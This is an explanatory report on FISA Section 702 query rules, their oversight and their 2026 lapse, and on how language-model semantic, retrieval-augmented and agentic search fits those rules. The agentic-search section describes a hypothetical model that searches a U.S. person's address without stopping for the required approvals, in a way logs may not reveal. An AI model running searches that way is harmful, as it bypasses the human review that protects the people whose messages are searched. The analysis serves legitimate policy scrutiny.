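# Language-model search in intelligence databases: queries, audit records and human review

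## Collected communications and the rules for searching them

Intelligence agencies keep databases of intercepted emails, phone calls and messages, and analysts search them for months or years after the interception. US law calls such a search a query. The rules for queries assume that a person types a name or an address, has a reason for typing it, and leaves a record that somebody else can check. Language models (the AI programs behind chatbots) and other machine-learning tools can label, match and search stored messages without anybody typing a search term, which makes it hard to say whether a query took place and who is responsible for it. Most arguments about the new tools are about how far the existing rules apply to them, so this section describes those rules first.

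The best-documented case is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress passed FISA in 1978, after revelations that the executive branch had spied on Americans for their political views. The original law required the government to show a judge probable cause for each target. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, requires no individual order when the target is a foreigner abroad, even though American phone and internet companies supply the messages. Some of those messages are to or from Americans. The statute lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection continues under a court approval that runs to March 2027.

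Much of what the public knows about the program's daily workings comes from the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*, which the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, published in April 2026. The report covers the procedures as they stood in 2025, and it has much more on approvals and audits than on the software analysts use. The staff also wrote a classified version with significant additional information.

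### One email, from collection to deletion

In a hypothetical case, a purchasing agent in a foreign capital, whom American analysts suspect of trying to buy missile parts, writes to an engineer in Ohio. The engineer is a U.S. person, a legal category that includes citizens, permanent residents, and certain U.S. companies and associations. The purchasing agent is not a U.S. person and so can be a surveillance target.

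An analyst proposes the agent's email address for collection. The analyst must reasonably judge that every known user of the address is a foreigner outside the United States, and that the agent is likely to have, receive or send foreign intelligence on a subject the court has approved. The four approved subjects are foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, the international drug trade. The law forbids picking the agent as a pretext for reading the engineer's mail, a practice known as reverse targeting. No judge rules on the agent individually. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

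The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can then direct the email company to hand over messages to and from the address. These include the engineer's reply, an example of what officials call incidental collection. The directive doesn't cover the engineer's other mail. Until 2017, the National Security Agency (NSA) also collected messages that only mentioned a target's address, a practice Congress has since banned.

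The email is now stored in a government system as raw information (official texts call it "unminimized"), meaning that nobody has yet applied the privacy rules on deletion and masking to it. Only the NSA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collect such information. Both can search at least some of it, as can the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which analyzes terrorist threats, but the amount each agency receives differs widely. The NCTC gets only the terrorism collection, so it does not receive our email about missile parts in raw form. The FBI normally receives the email only if the purchasing agent is relevant to one of the FBI's own open, full national security investigations. About 3 percent of all targets met that test in 2025.

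Some months later an analyst searches for the purchasing agent's address and finds the email to Ohio. That is an ordinary query. A colleague finds the same email by searching for the engineer's address, but that is a U.S.-person query, which has extra rules on reasons, records and sometimes approval. The legal difference is the term each analyst typed. The four agencies' procedures define a query as using "one or more terms" to retrieve raw information, so under that wording an analyst who just scrolls through a target's mailbox makes no query. This may happen in practice. The Justice Department told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board of anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff go through the data by hand instead of running queries.

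If the analyst decides the email matters and writes a report, the report normally replaces the engineer's name with a placeholder such as "a U.S. person". It can include the name if the engineer consents, or if readers need it to understand the foreign intelligence or judge its importance. Evidence of a crime can go to law enforcement under a separate provision.

If nobody finds a use for the email, the agency eventually has to delete it. The NSA's published procedures have generally set the limit at five years after the certification authorizing the collection expires, with exceptions, and the other agencies have their own schedules. The agency usually has to delete the email sooner if the purchasing agent turns out to be an American or to have been inside the United States. A finished report that draws on the email can be kept after the email is deleted.

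### The three procedures and the query standard

Each of those stages falls under one of three documents that the government submits every year to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court. Targeting procedures govern whom the NSA and FBI may target. Querying procedures govern how analysts retrieve what is already in the database. Minimization procedures govern how long an agency keeps information about Americans and in what form it may share it. They also place some limits on collection. Querying procedures are the newest of the three. Congress first required them as a separate document in 2018. The court checks all three against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

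In February 2025, the court rejected the NSA's and CIA's minimization and querying procedures when the government asked to add the drug trade as a subject. The problem arose from the definition of foreign intelligence information. Information about foreigners qualifies if it "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself against listed threats, but information about a U.S. person must be necessary for that purpose. The court expected drug collection to bring in a lot of material about Americans that might help a prosecutor without meeting the necessity standard, and the draft procedures did not deal with it adequately. The agencies rewrote them, and the court approved the new versions in April.

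Every query of raw Section 702 information, whether about an American or not, has to meet a standard with three parts, unless the procedures specifically except it:

1. Purpose: the person running the query must be seeking to retrieve foreign intelligence information.
2. Justification: that person must have a specific factual basis for believing the query reasonably likely to retrieve such information.
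3. Design: the person must use a query "reasonably tailored" to retrieve foreign intelligence information without unnecessarily retrieving anything else.

In the Ohio case, the purchasing agent's messages about missile parts would probably supply the factual basis for searching the engineer's address. Searching the engineer's surname alone would be harder to justify. The Board's staff count using a surname, place name or other common word as the only search term among common query errors. A person holds the purpose and factual basis for a query, and the procedures attribute both to "the person conducting the query".

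### Extra steps for searches about Americans

A U.S.-person query uses a term that is reasonably likely to identify one or more specific U.S. persons. The "person" is often a company, and the term may even refer to infrastructure inside the country. The statute requires all four agencies to keep a record of every such term, but their rules otherwise differ.

| Agency | Raw information it can search | Extra steps for a U.S.-person query |
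|---|---|---|
| NSA | The widest holding, across all four subjects | Approval before the query; record of the term |
| FBI | Targets relevant to its own open, full national security investigations; generally no drug collection | Deliberate choice to include Section 702 data; written factual reason; approval by a supervisor or attorney, or someone higher for some terms; record of term, date, user and reason; audit afterwards |
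| CIA | A portion of the collection, including the drug trade | Record of the term; written statement of facts for searches of message content |
| NCTC | Terrorism collection only | Record of the term; written statement of facts for searches of message content |

The FBI's list is the longest because its record was the worst. Its analysts often use one system to search many datasets at once. Until the summer of 2021, that system included raw Section 702 data unless the user opted out, and many users never did. The FBI then reversed the default, and its U.S.-person queries fell by 93 percent, from 3,171,012 in the first half of that year to 223,041 in the second. The new default does not explain the whole drop, because one user accounted for nearly all of the first-half queries by running a few very large batches of terms to find possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat.

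Congress wrote the default and several other FBI reforms into law in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the changes. FBI employees must now write down the factual basis for a U.S.-person query before running it. A supervisor or attorney must also approve the query, though a threat to life can excuse this approval. The FBI's Deputy Director must approve terms that identify elected officials, candidates, political organizations or the news media, and an FBI attorney must approve terms that identify religious organizations or their prominent members. RISAA also ended most searches aimed solely at finding evidence of a crime, except in response to threats to life or to find material the government must preserve or produce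 in litigation. It made training annual.

A batch job lets an employee run many terms at once under a single justification, for instance every number in a phone that soldiers recovered from a battlefield. An FBI attorney has to approve each batch, and each term in it has to meet the query standard on its own. If two numbers out of fifty fail, the reviewers count all fifty as violations. The FBI ran 673 queries in batches in 2024 and 3,486 in 2025. RISAA applies the attorney rule to batch technology "or successor tool", which could include software that writes its own searches.

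Other parts of the Act widened the program by adding the drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence and expanding the range of companies the government can compel to help. The Act did not require a warrant for searches about Americans, and whether to require one remains the main dispute in Congress.

The FBI's use of U.S.-person search terms fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The Justice Department suggested to the Board that paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of discipline may be discouraging searches, including justified ones. Neither the department nor the FBI has studied the reasons systematically.

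### Collection under Executive Order 12333

Section 702 covers only part of what the agencies intercept. When the NSA collects abroad without compelling an American company to help, it generally works under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended. If the purchasing agent had used a foreign email provider and the NSA had intercepted the traffic overseas, the same email to Ohio could be in a government database with no court certification covering its collection.

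No court supervises that collection. The Attorney General approves the procedures for handling it, which restrict searches aimed at Americans and in some cases require senior approval. But Congress has not set a query standard for this data or required the agencies to submit their search rules to a judge, and the approvals, audits and yearly counts in RISAA apply to Section 702 information, not to this data. The order also allows bulk collection, meaning collection without individual targets, whereas the Board has twice concluded that Section 702 is not a bulk program.

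The newer Executive Order 14086, from October 2022, covers both. The order, which a president can revoke, requires signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate. It lists twelve objectives that can justify signals intelligence and rules out four others.

### Who watches the searches

Apart from the supervisors and attorneys who approve queries in advance, the people who check on searches see them afterwards, and each sees a different part:

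- The FISA Court reads the yearly certifications, the procedures and the government's reports of violations, and it can demand samples of actual queries with their reasons and results, as it did for the drug collection.
- The Justice Department's National Security Division receives logs of the FBI's U.S.-person queries, showing the term, the date, the analyst and the written reason, and it samples the FBI's other queries.
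- Inspectors general can interview staff and examine internal audit reports, and the Justice Department's own inspector general did both for a review of FBI querying in October 2025.
- The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gets classified briefings and documents from all four agencies, though it issued its 2026 study as a staff report without a vote by a quorum of members.
- Congress receives query counts, disciplinary reports and notices of court transcripts, and certain leaders, committee heads and designated staff may attend the court's hearings under procedures that keep attendance limited.

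The National Security Division examines U.S.-person queries most closely, because RISAA required the Justice Department to review each one within 180 days. The requirement covers only queries that the FBI has identified as U.S.-person queries, so this review misses searches that FBI systems mislabel or never log. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress set the requirement to end after two years, or when the Attorney General certifies that the FBI has its own audit process.

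### The law in December 2026

RISAA extended Section 702 only to April 20, 2026, and Congress later moved the date to June 12. On June 11, the House failed to pass another short extension and members left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). The repeal took effect automatically the next day.

Very little changed in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps any existing court order or directive in force until it expires. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the FISA Court gave a one-year approval in March 2026. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, puts the end date at March 17, 2027. Until then, the repealed provisions, including the query rules, still govern activity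 under the existing orders, and the court still supervises it. Companies must still comply and remain protected from lawsuits.

After that date, without new legislation, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The purchasing agent in the example might qualify if analysts could tie the missile parts to a government, but many of the other 349,823 targets might not. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to look for other ways to collect on the same targets and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order would rest on presidential authority, as collection under Executive Order 12333 does.

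In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director wrote to Congress asking it to restore the law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress arrives (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before then, and expects that a renewal early next year would produce "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge that he opposes renewal in the outgoing Congress without major reforms. *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (Common Dreams, 2026) covers a joint letter in which advocacy groups argued against using the defense bill.

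Negotiators from the two chambers had not settled the question by November 18. On December 4, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a community-written news summary, still described the statute as lapsed and gave no update on whether the defense bill would revive it.

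## How search with a language model differs from keyword search

The query rules suit keyword search, in which an analyst chooses the words and the software finds the messages that contain them. Language models have made other kinds of search practical. They can match messages by meaning, write an answer from the messages they find, or generate their own search terms. In each case the software makes some choices that an analyst used to make.

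### Keyword search

When an analyst types a word, a keyword search engine looks it up in an index built beforehand, much like the index at the back of a book, instead of reading through every message. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, describes the two parts of this index. A lexicon lists all the terms in the collection, and each term has a postings list of the documents that contain it. Engineers call this an inverted index because it leads from words to documents.

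Suppose a tiny database holds two messages, the first of them from the purchasing agent to the engineer in Ohio:

- Message A: "Can you ship the rocket components by Friday?"
- Message B: "Which parts of the contract need a signature?"

The postings lists for "rocket" and "components" contain message A, and those for "parts" and "contract" contain message B. An analyst types "missile parts". *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) explains that the software fetches the postings list for each query word and goes through the lists to put together the results. "Missile" has no list because neither message uses the word, and "parts" leads only to message B. The analyst gets nothing if the software requires both words, and only the message about a contract if one word is enough. Either way, the search misses the message about rocket components.

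In a database of millions of messages, a common word can match more than anyone could read, so the engine scores the matches and lists the highest-scoring ones first. BM25, a scoring formula from the 1990s that engineers still use, gives rare words more weight than common ones. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and the formula adjusts for long documents.

"Retrieval" has two meanings here. Search engineers use it for the step that narrows a huge collection to perhaps a few thousand candidates before ranking. Under Section 702, retrieving raw information is part of the definition of a query. Software can retrieve candidates in the engineers' sense without showing anyone a message.

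In a keyword search, the analyst chooses the terms, and the software finds the messages that contain them and ranks the results. Anyone can see why a message came up, because the typed word is in it. But the analyst has to guess the words other people used, including slang, code words and foreign-language equivalents. Keyword search works very well for an exact identifier, such as the engineer's email address, because there is nothing to guess.

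### Semantic search

Semantic search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A language model makes an embedding of each message in advance, and the stored embeddings form a second index. When an analyst types a query, the model makes an embedding of the query, and the software looks for the stored embeddings closest to it. *Searching Dense Representations with Inverted Indexes* (2023) describes this as a search for nearest neighbors. Engineers train such models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, so that both texts get similar embeddings.

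The comparison is simple arithmetic. Suppose the embeddings have only three numbers each:

- Query, "missile parts": (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- Message A, on rocket components: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- Message B, on the contract: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

Each list is a unit vector, which means that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. Nearly all leading retrieval models use unit vectors, because the usual measure of closeness, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is then easy to calculate. The software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results:

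- Query and A: (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) + (0 × 0) = 0.96
- Query and B: (0.8 × 0) + (0.6 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.8) = 0.36

Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Message A therefore ranks first and Message B second, even though B shares the word "parts" with the query and A shares no word with it.

These numbers are invented. Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a person generally can't say what any one of them stands for, so the results are harder to explain than keyword matches. In a keyword search, the user can see which words matched, whereas a score of 0.96 only shows that the model placed two texts close together.

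Semantic search also gives every message in the database a score, however irrelevant the message is, so somebody has to set a cutoff, such as the top 100 messages or everything that scores above 0.8. With a fixed top 100 and no minimum score, an analyst who searches for something that isn't in the database still gets 100 messages. This makes the rule that a query must be reasonably tailored harder to apply, because the number of messages returned depends partly on a setting that the analyst may never see.

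A language-model search can return messages from Americans whose names or addresses nobody entered. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, a July 2026 article by Faiza Patel, gives the example of a model used to find the organizer of a protest, which could turn up a person whose messages never contain the word "protest". Keyword search can also turn up Americans nobody searched for, such as when an analyst searches for a foreign target's address, but each result must contain the term the analyst entered.

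A search engine can also use embeddings in a less obvious way. *UniDex* (2025) presents a system in which a model converts the query into a set of codes and the software looks them up in an inverted index. The index works in the traditional way, but the model produces the search terms instead of a person typing them. An agency could truthfully tell an overseer that its system searches an index of terms without revealing whether a person or a model chose the terms used in a search.

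### Missed messages and hybrid search

Semantic search can miss simple matches. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called LIMIT, built from 50,000 short, invented profiles of people and the things they like. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. Leading embedding models found roughly 20 percent of the correct profiles at best in their first 100 results, while BM25, a keyword method, found nearly all of them.

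Even on a much smaller version with only 46 profiles, none of the embedding models could reliably put both correct profiles in its top 20. Training a model on similar examples barely improved its score, so unfamiliar material wasn't the problem.

Part of the explanation is geometric. Suppose engineers want a system that could return any possible set of *k* documents from a collection of *n*, with every correct document scoring at least 2γ higher than every incorrect one. (The gap between messages A and B above is 0.60.) Each set then needs a query vector of its own, and these vectors must lie at least 2γ apart, because otherwise two of them would favor the same documents. Only so many points can keep that distance from each other on a sphere. More points fit if the embedding has more numbers, or dimensions. Weller and colleagues turn this into a minimum for the number of dimensions, *d*:

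*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets of *k* documents in a collection of *n*. With a gap of 0.2, which the team considers roughly standard, a million documents and sets of 100 require at least 425 dimensions. For 100 million documents and sets of 1,000, the minimum is 5,217, which is more than the largest embeddings researchers use (about 4,096). Real systems would need more than the minimum. For 100 documents and sets of two, the formula gives 4 dimensions, but an experiment that adjusted the vectors directly to fit the correct answers needed more than 18.

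It is uncertain how much this matters for an intelligence database. Analysts will never need most of the possible sets, and the proof doesn't cover searches that can tolerate a few mistakes. The team also designed LIMIT to be difficult, by making the correct pairs overlap as much as possible, and it can't predict which real searches will fail. Geometry doesn't explain every failure either, because 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 profiles and the models had far more. Still, the models failed on very simple queries, so an analyst who searches by meaning may find nothing useful even when the database holds useful records.

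In another version of the test, the team replaced the things people liked with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". The score of BM25, the keyword search method, fell by more than 89 percent and ended up below those of most embedding models. The score of one of these models, Qwen3 Embedding, fell by 38.9 percent. Keyword search has the same problem matching "missile parts" with "rocket components".

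Shortcuts that make semantic search faster can also make it miss more documents. Comparing a query with hundreds of millions of embeddings takes a long time, so many systems group similar embeddings into clusters and search only the clusters nearest to the query. *Hybrid Inverted Index Is a Robust Accelerator for Dense Retrieval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the relevant document may be in a cluster the system doesn't search. The researchers indexed important words alongside the clusters, which recovered the lost quality on standard tests.

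Hybrid search runs a keyword search and a semantic search side by side, then merges the two lists. One simple version ranks messages by a weighted average of their two scores. Suppose message B gets a keyword score of 0.5, because it contains one of the two query words, and message A gets 0. If both methods count equally, message A scores 0.48 and message B scores 0.43, so message A, about the rocket components, stays first. If an engineer instead gives the keyword score a weight of 60 percent, message A scores about 0.38 and message B about 0.44 for the same query, and the contract comes first.

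### Answers written from retrieved messages

The methods above give the analyst a list of messages to read, while retrieval-augmented generation gives a written answer to the analyst's question. The software first retrieves texts that seem relevant, usually by one of those methods. It then puts them in the language model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer from them, often with references to the texts it used.

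A chatbot with no search function can draw only on its training and on what the user has typed. Retrieval gives the model access to messages written after it was trained, and the reader can check the answer against the retrieved messages. But the software now selects the messages and the model selects which facts from them to mention, so the analyst may never open a message that the answer left out.

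The answer can be wrong in several ways. If the search misses the important email, the answer will be incomplete however carefully the model summarizes the rest. The model may also write something that no retrieved text supports, an error researchers call hallucination. For instance, given messages A and B, a model might report that the engineer needs to sign a contract for rocket components when the components are in one message and the contract is in the other. The references would point to real messages, but nothing in them links the contract to the components.

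The Just Security article calls hallucination well established but gives no figures for how often it happens. A 2025 result suggests that models can be very accurate when given the right texts and a simple question. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once. It named the correct profiles every time, while the best embedding model placed fewer than 60 percent of them in its top two. However, looking up who likes what in 46 short profiles is much easier than summarizing months of guarded correspondence between people who may be lying to each other, and the test didn't measure unsupported statements in longer answers.

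Two directives for American intelligence agencies, ICD 203 and ICD 206, require analysts to document the source of each claim in a finished report, describe how credible the sources are, and separate what they know from what they infer. A Just Security article expresses doubt that language models can meet these standards, because their statements come from statistical patterns in training data and not from identifiable sources. That objection is strongest when a model answers from training alone. With retrieval, a reader can at least open the cited messages and compare them with the answer. According to the article, retrieval might help but is unproven for intelligence work, and the government hasn't disclosed whether it uses retrieval.

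A model can also combine the retrieved texts with general knowledge from its training. This helps with vague or coded language, but it also creates a privacy risk. An analyst who wants to know the name behind "a U.S. person" in a report has to make a formal request, which leaves a record. Just Security argues that a model with several such reports could identify the person without a request. In our example, a few details about a company in Ohio and its products might be enough.

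### Agentic search

In agentic search, the model also decides what to search for. It writes a query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query, until it has an answer or reaches a limit that engineers have set. Suppose an analyst asks such a system who is supplying the purchasing agent. The search might go like this:

1. The model searches for the purchasing agent's email address and finds message A.
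2. Message A mentions rocket components, so the model runs a semantic search for other messages about them.
3. One result is a reply from the engineer in Ohio, with the engineer's address in it.
4. The model searches for that address to find the engineer's other messages to foreign targets.
5. It writes a summary that names the engineer as a possible supplier.

The analyst typed one question about a foreigner and may not have known that the engineer existed, but the search for the engineer's address used a term that identifies a U.S. person. A person following the same trail by hand has to stop at that point and satisfy the rules for U.S.-person queries. An agentic system will stop there only if its designers build that in.

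Agentic search can work without embeddings, because a model can use an ordinary keyword index and try more words than a person would. If "missile parts" brings up nothing useful, it can try "rocket components", then the same phrase in other languages. This overcomes much of the weakness of keyword search. The search terms may look exactly like ones an analyst would type, so someone checking the logs may be unable to tell from the terms alone whether a model or an analyst wrote them.

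Agents also run kinds of searches that people rarely run. Weller and colleagues mention BrowseComp, a test for search agents in which each question has five or more conditions. Answering such questions requires unusual combinations of documents, which embedding models have the most trouble returning. An agent can recover from a poor result by searching again, but it can also make a mistake early on, such as confusing two people with the same surname, and base all its later searches on it.

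The table shows how the choices are typically divided. Engineers make some of them long before the analyst sits down.

| Type of search | The analyst chooses | Engineers set in advance | The software determines during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | The exact words or identifiers | The ranking formula | Which messages contain the terms, and their order |
| Semantic | A phrase or question | The embedding model and the cut-off | Which messages are close enough in meaning |
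| Hybrid | Words, a phrase or an identifier | The weight of each method | The merged order |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | A question | How many texts the model receives, and its instructions | Which texts to use and what the answer says |
| Agentic | A question or goal | Which databases the model can reach, and when it must stop or ask | Every later search term, what to read and when to finish |

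### What is publicly known about the agencies' tools

Public documents show that American agencies use automated tools on intercepted communications, but they reveal much less about how the tools work. No public court document says that a language model searches Section 702 data.

The best-known older tool is the NSA's XKEYSCORE. In July 2013 the Guardian published leaked NSA training slides that described it as a search system covering "nearly everything a typical user does on the internet". The NSA took in so much data that it could store some of it for only 24 hours. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wrote a report on the tool in 2020, with long passages blacked out. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* points out that the readable parts use the vocabulary of search engines, especially indexing. This is good evidence that the NSA had something like a search engine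 for intercepted traffic. It doesn't show what the NSA uses today, and the slides predate the language models behind current chatbots.

In its 2023 annual review, the FISA Court approved NSA procedures that separate "processing" from querying. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* explains that processing includes labeling or indexing data before an analyst runs a query. In many cases, nobody could query the data without this step. The court also examined a classified NSA system that automatically creates smaller datasets from a larger pool of raw information. Analysts must still submit a query to retrieve anything from the smaller datasets.

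In 2024 the court considered a CIA system that ODNI (2024) described as a new capability for processing Section 702 information more efficiently "in a manner that does not involve a query". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*, quotes the court as saying the system was meant to help CIA staff "review large volumes of information efficiently". The details are redacted, but according to the Texas Law Review note, the opinion shows that the system mines and processes data as soon as the CIA receives it. Analysts who want to use the processed data must opt in when they submit a query, and the system then returns only information related to the query's terms.

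The note concludes that a search engine with a language model "likely approximates" these NSA and CIA systems. This is the author's inference, and the public court texts do not confirm it. The inference is based mainly on the fact that the CIA system prepares data on arrival, before anyone runs a query, just as a semantic search engine makes its embeddings in advance. But a keyword index also prepares data in advance, as would software that translates messages, transcribes phone calls or labels either by topic. None of these needs embeddings or a large language model. The reasoning is also partly circular. The note bases its account of semantic search largely on one hybrid design from 2020, chosen because it was likely similar to the CIA system, and then finds that the two are likely analogous.

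The inference could still be right. Semantic search was an established research field by 2022, so the technology was available in time for both systems. An agency with far more messages than it can read also has an obvious use for it. Just Security is more cautious about the record, saying that if the court has considered AI in the Section 702 program, its analysis remains classified.

The evidence that the government uses commercial language models on classified work is firmer, though most of it comes from press reports, which the Texas Law Review note summarizes, and concerns other tasks. In 2025 the Defense Department gave companies including Anthropic and OpenAI $200 million contracts for access to their technology. Anthropic's Claude soon received clearance to handle classified information, and its use spread through the defense and intelligence agencies. In February 2026 the Wall Street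 Journal reported that the Pentagon had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Later reports described the model as essential to US targeting in Iran. By then Anthropic had fallen out with the department, but it continued to support the use of its models for foreign intelligence.

CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in mid-2026 that the agency couldn't wait for a risk-free approach to new technology and had to be "aggressive" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In August, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA's key role in the government's voluntary program for testing models could explain some of that interest.

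*NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, September 2026) is the report closest to the subject of search. In it, the NSA's cybersecurity chief said that AI tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks. The remark suggests that the NSA sees large-scale data analysis as a use for AI, but a "data trove" at the NSA could be network logs or malware samples as easily as intercepted email. Likewise, a model on a classified network might translate documents or write code without being connected to the databases that hold raw Section 702 information.

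## When machine processing counts as a query

The query standard and the rules on records apply to a machine's work on intercepted messages only if some of that work is a query. The limits on keeping and sharing the data apply either way.

The main public authorities are two FISA Court rulings, one from April 11, 2023 on the NSA and one from April 4, 2024 on the CIA. Under both, a good deal of machine processing of raw information does not count as a query. No public ruling addresses embeddings, automatic summaries or models that write their own searches, so how the definitions apply to them is open to interpretation.

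### The two definitions

Section 702 defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" the raw contents or noncontents of collected communications. Contents are the message itself, and noncontents are details such as its sender and time.

The definition of a query covers any use of terms that retrieves raw information, whether an analyst or a program supplied the terms. It doesn't mention a person, and any role for a person comes only from the separate query standard.

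The NCTC's procedures, as quoted in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), still treat information as raw if software has processed it "only as necessary" for someone to judge its intelligence value. An email that software has decoded into readable text would be a clear example.

In 2023 the NSA rewrote its definition of processing and excluded processing from its definition of a query. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* gives the full wording, which covers two kinds of action:

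- any action "necessary to convert unminimized Section 702-acquired information into an intelligible form"
- "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize such information"

Two limits apply to both kinds. An action is not processing if it:

- "presents information for human inspection", or
- without human inspection, "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for investigative, analytic or preventive purposes.

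In the case of the purchasing agent's email to the engineer in Ohio, software that decodes the intercepted traffic into a readable message does the first kind of processing, and software that labels the message "English" or "weapons" does the second. Putting the message on an analyst's screen crosses the first limit. A program that used the message to block the engineer's next export shipment would cross the second limit, even if nobody had read the message.

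The definition requires a conversion to be necessary, but a machine doesn't have to initiate it. Labeling and organizing must be machine-initiated but don't have to be necessary, so this second category is much broader for modern software, which can identify and organize messages in ways that no analyst strictly needs.

### The 2023 ruling on the NSA

Judge Rudolph Contreras approved the new wording. ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, said the change "clarified" what processing means. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says more bluntly that the change let the NSA process data without following the requirements for queries. The court concluded that this work had never been a query, and if that is right, both descriptions are accurate.

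According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the court's argument depends on the word "retrieve". Retrieval is the core of a query, and the court treated everything from supplying the terms to retrieving the information as a single action. Building an index is not part of that action, because nobody has yet supplied a term. By the same reasoning, an agency should not be able to split one search in two by calling the matching "processing" and only the display a "query".

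The court also considered the purpose of the query rules. Congress wanted to protect Americans from unreasonable invasions of privacy, and in the court's view that concern arises only when the government discloses or uses an American's information. Data that software has merely converted into "queryable forms" is not disclosed or used until somebody retrieves it.

The second limit on processing follows from this. The court's example was an algorithm that adds someone to a no-fly list. The person can't board a plane, even though no analyst has looked at a message, so the NSA can't treat the algorithm's work as processing. For the court, it makes no difference whether a human analyst or an algorithm does the inspecting. This is hard to apply because a program that labels a message by topic also analyzes it in some sense, so whether a program's work counts as processing must depend on what happens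 after the analysis.

The two definitions leave a gap. An action that crosses one of the limits loses the exemption for processing, but it is a query only if it uses terms to retrieve something. An algorithm that looked up named travelers in the database would clearly do that. One that read every stored message and picked out dangerous people by their writing might use no terms, and then it would be neither processing nor, on a literal reading, a query. The court was satisfied that automated actions that raise privacy concerns remain under the ordinary querying and minimization rules, though its reasoning about purpose supports that result better than the text does.

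The court applied the same test to the NSA system that builds smaller datasets, which analysts can open only with a query. It called the system's operations "machine-initiated actions" that neither retrieved information for a person to inspect nor made affirmative use of it. The court added that the smaller datasets were less likely to contain information about Americans than the larger pool they came from.

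Like the NSA's system, a tool that gathered every message mentioning an Ohio company would be organizing information, and analysts would need a query to open the result. But it would concentrate information about Americans, which the NSA's system thinned out. The published reasoning doesn't show how much the court relied on this difference.

In its Fourth Amendment analysis, the court weighed the intrusion on privacy against the government's interest in foreign intelligence. It found processing minimally intrusive compared with human review and thought it might protect people, presumably because better-sorted data exposes fewer irrelevant messages to analysts. By ODNI's page references, the court devoted about fifteen pages to whether the processing changes fit the statute and two to whether they fit the Constitution. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* points out that the court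 didn't explain why a machine's work intrudes less than a person's, which is itself a large dispute. The court also didn't decide how an automated query, as opposed to processing, would affect the balance.

### An exemption that Congress did not write

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* objects that the NSA's exemption for processing allows intelligence analysis outside the bounds of Section 702, because the statute contains no such exception. Congress defined the word "query", and an agency can't narrow that definition through its own procedures. A program that uses a list of words to pull messages out of storage for sorting has used terms to retrieve raw information, and the statute doesn't require that a person read the results.

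The court concluded that the exemption only clarifies what "retrieve" already meant and does not exclude anything the statute covers. The NSA's own definition of "processing" leaves out any automated action that retrieves raw information for human use or makes affirmative use of it, so the query rules can still apply to those actions.

This is convincing for the first kind of processing, because software has to decode a message before anyone can search it. The query standard would also make no sense, because nobody could have a specific factual basis for believing that each of a million undecoded messages contains foreign intelligence.

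The answer is weaker for the second kind, identifying and curating messages, because these steps are close to what analysts do when they search, and the definition doesn't require them to be necessary. An agency could do much of the analytic work in advance, on everybody's messages, and leave only the last step to a query. The court would reply that the privacy harm occurs at that last step. If so, protection against that harm depends on whether the step actually follows the query rules, with a reason and a record.

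The note defends the court's result despite the objection. The note's own test is whether a system makes protected information observable, and it argues that the approved processes couldn't do that unless a person started a query.

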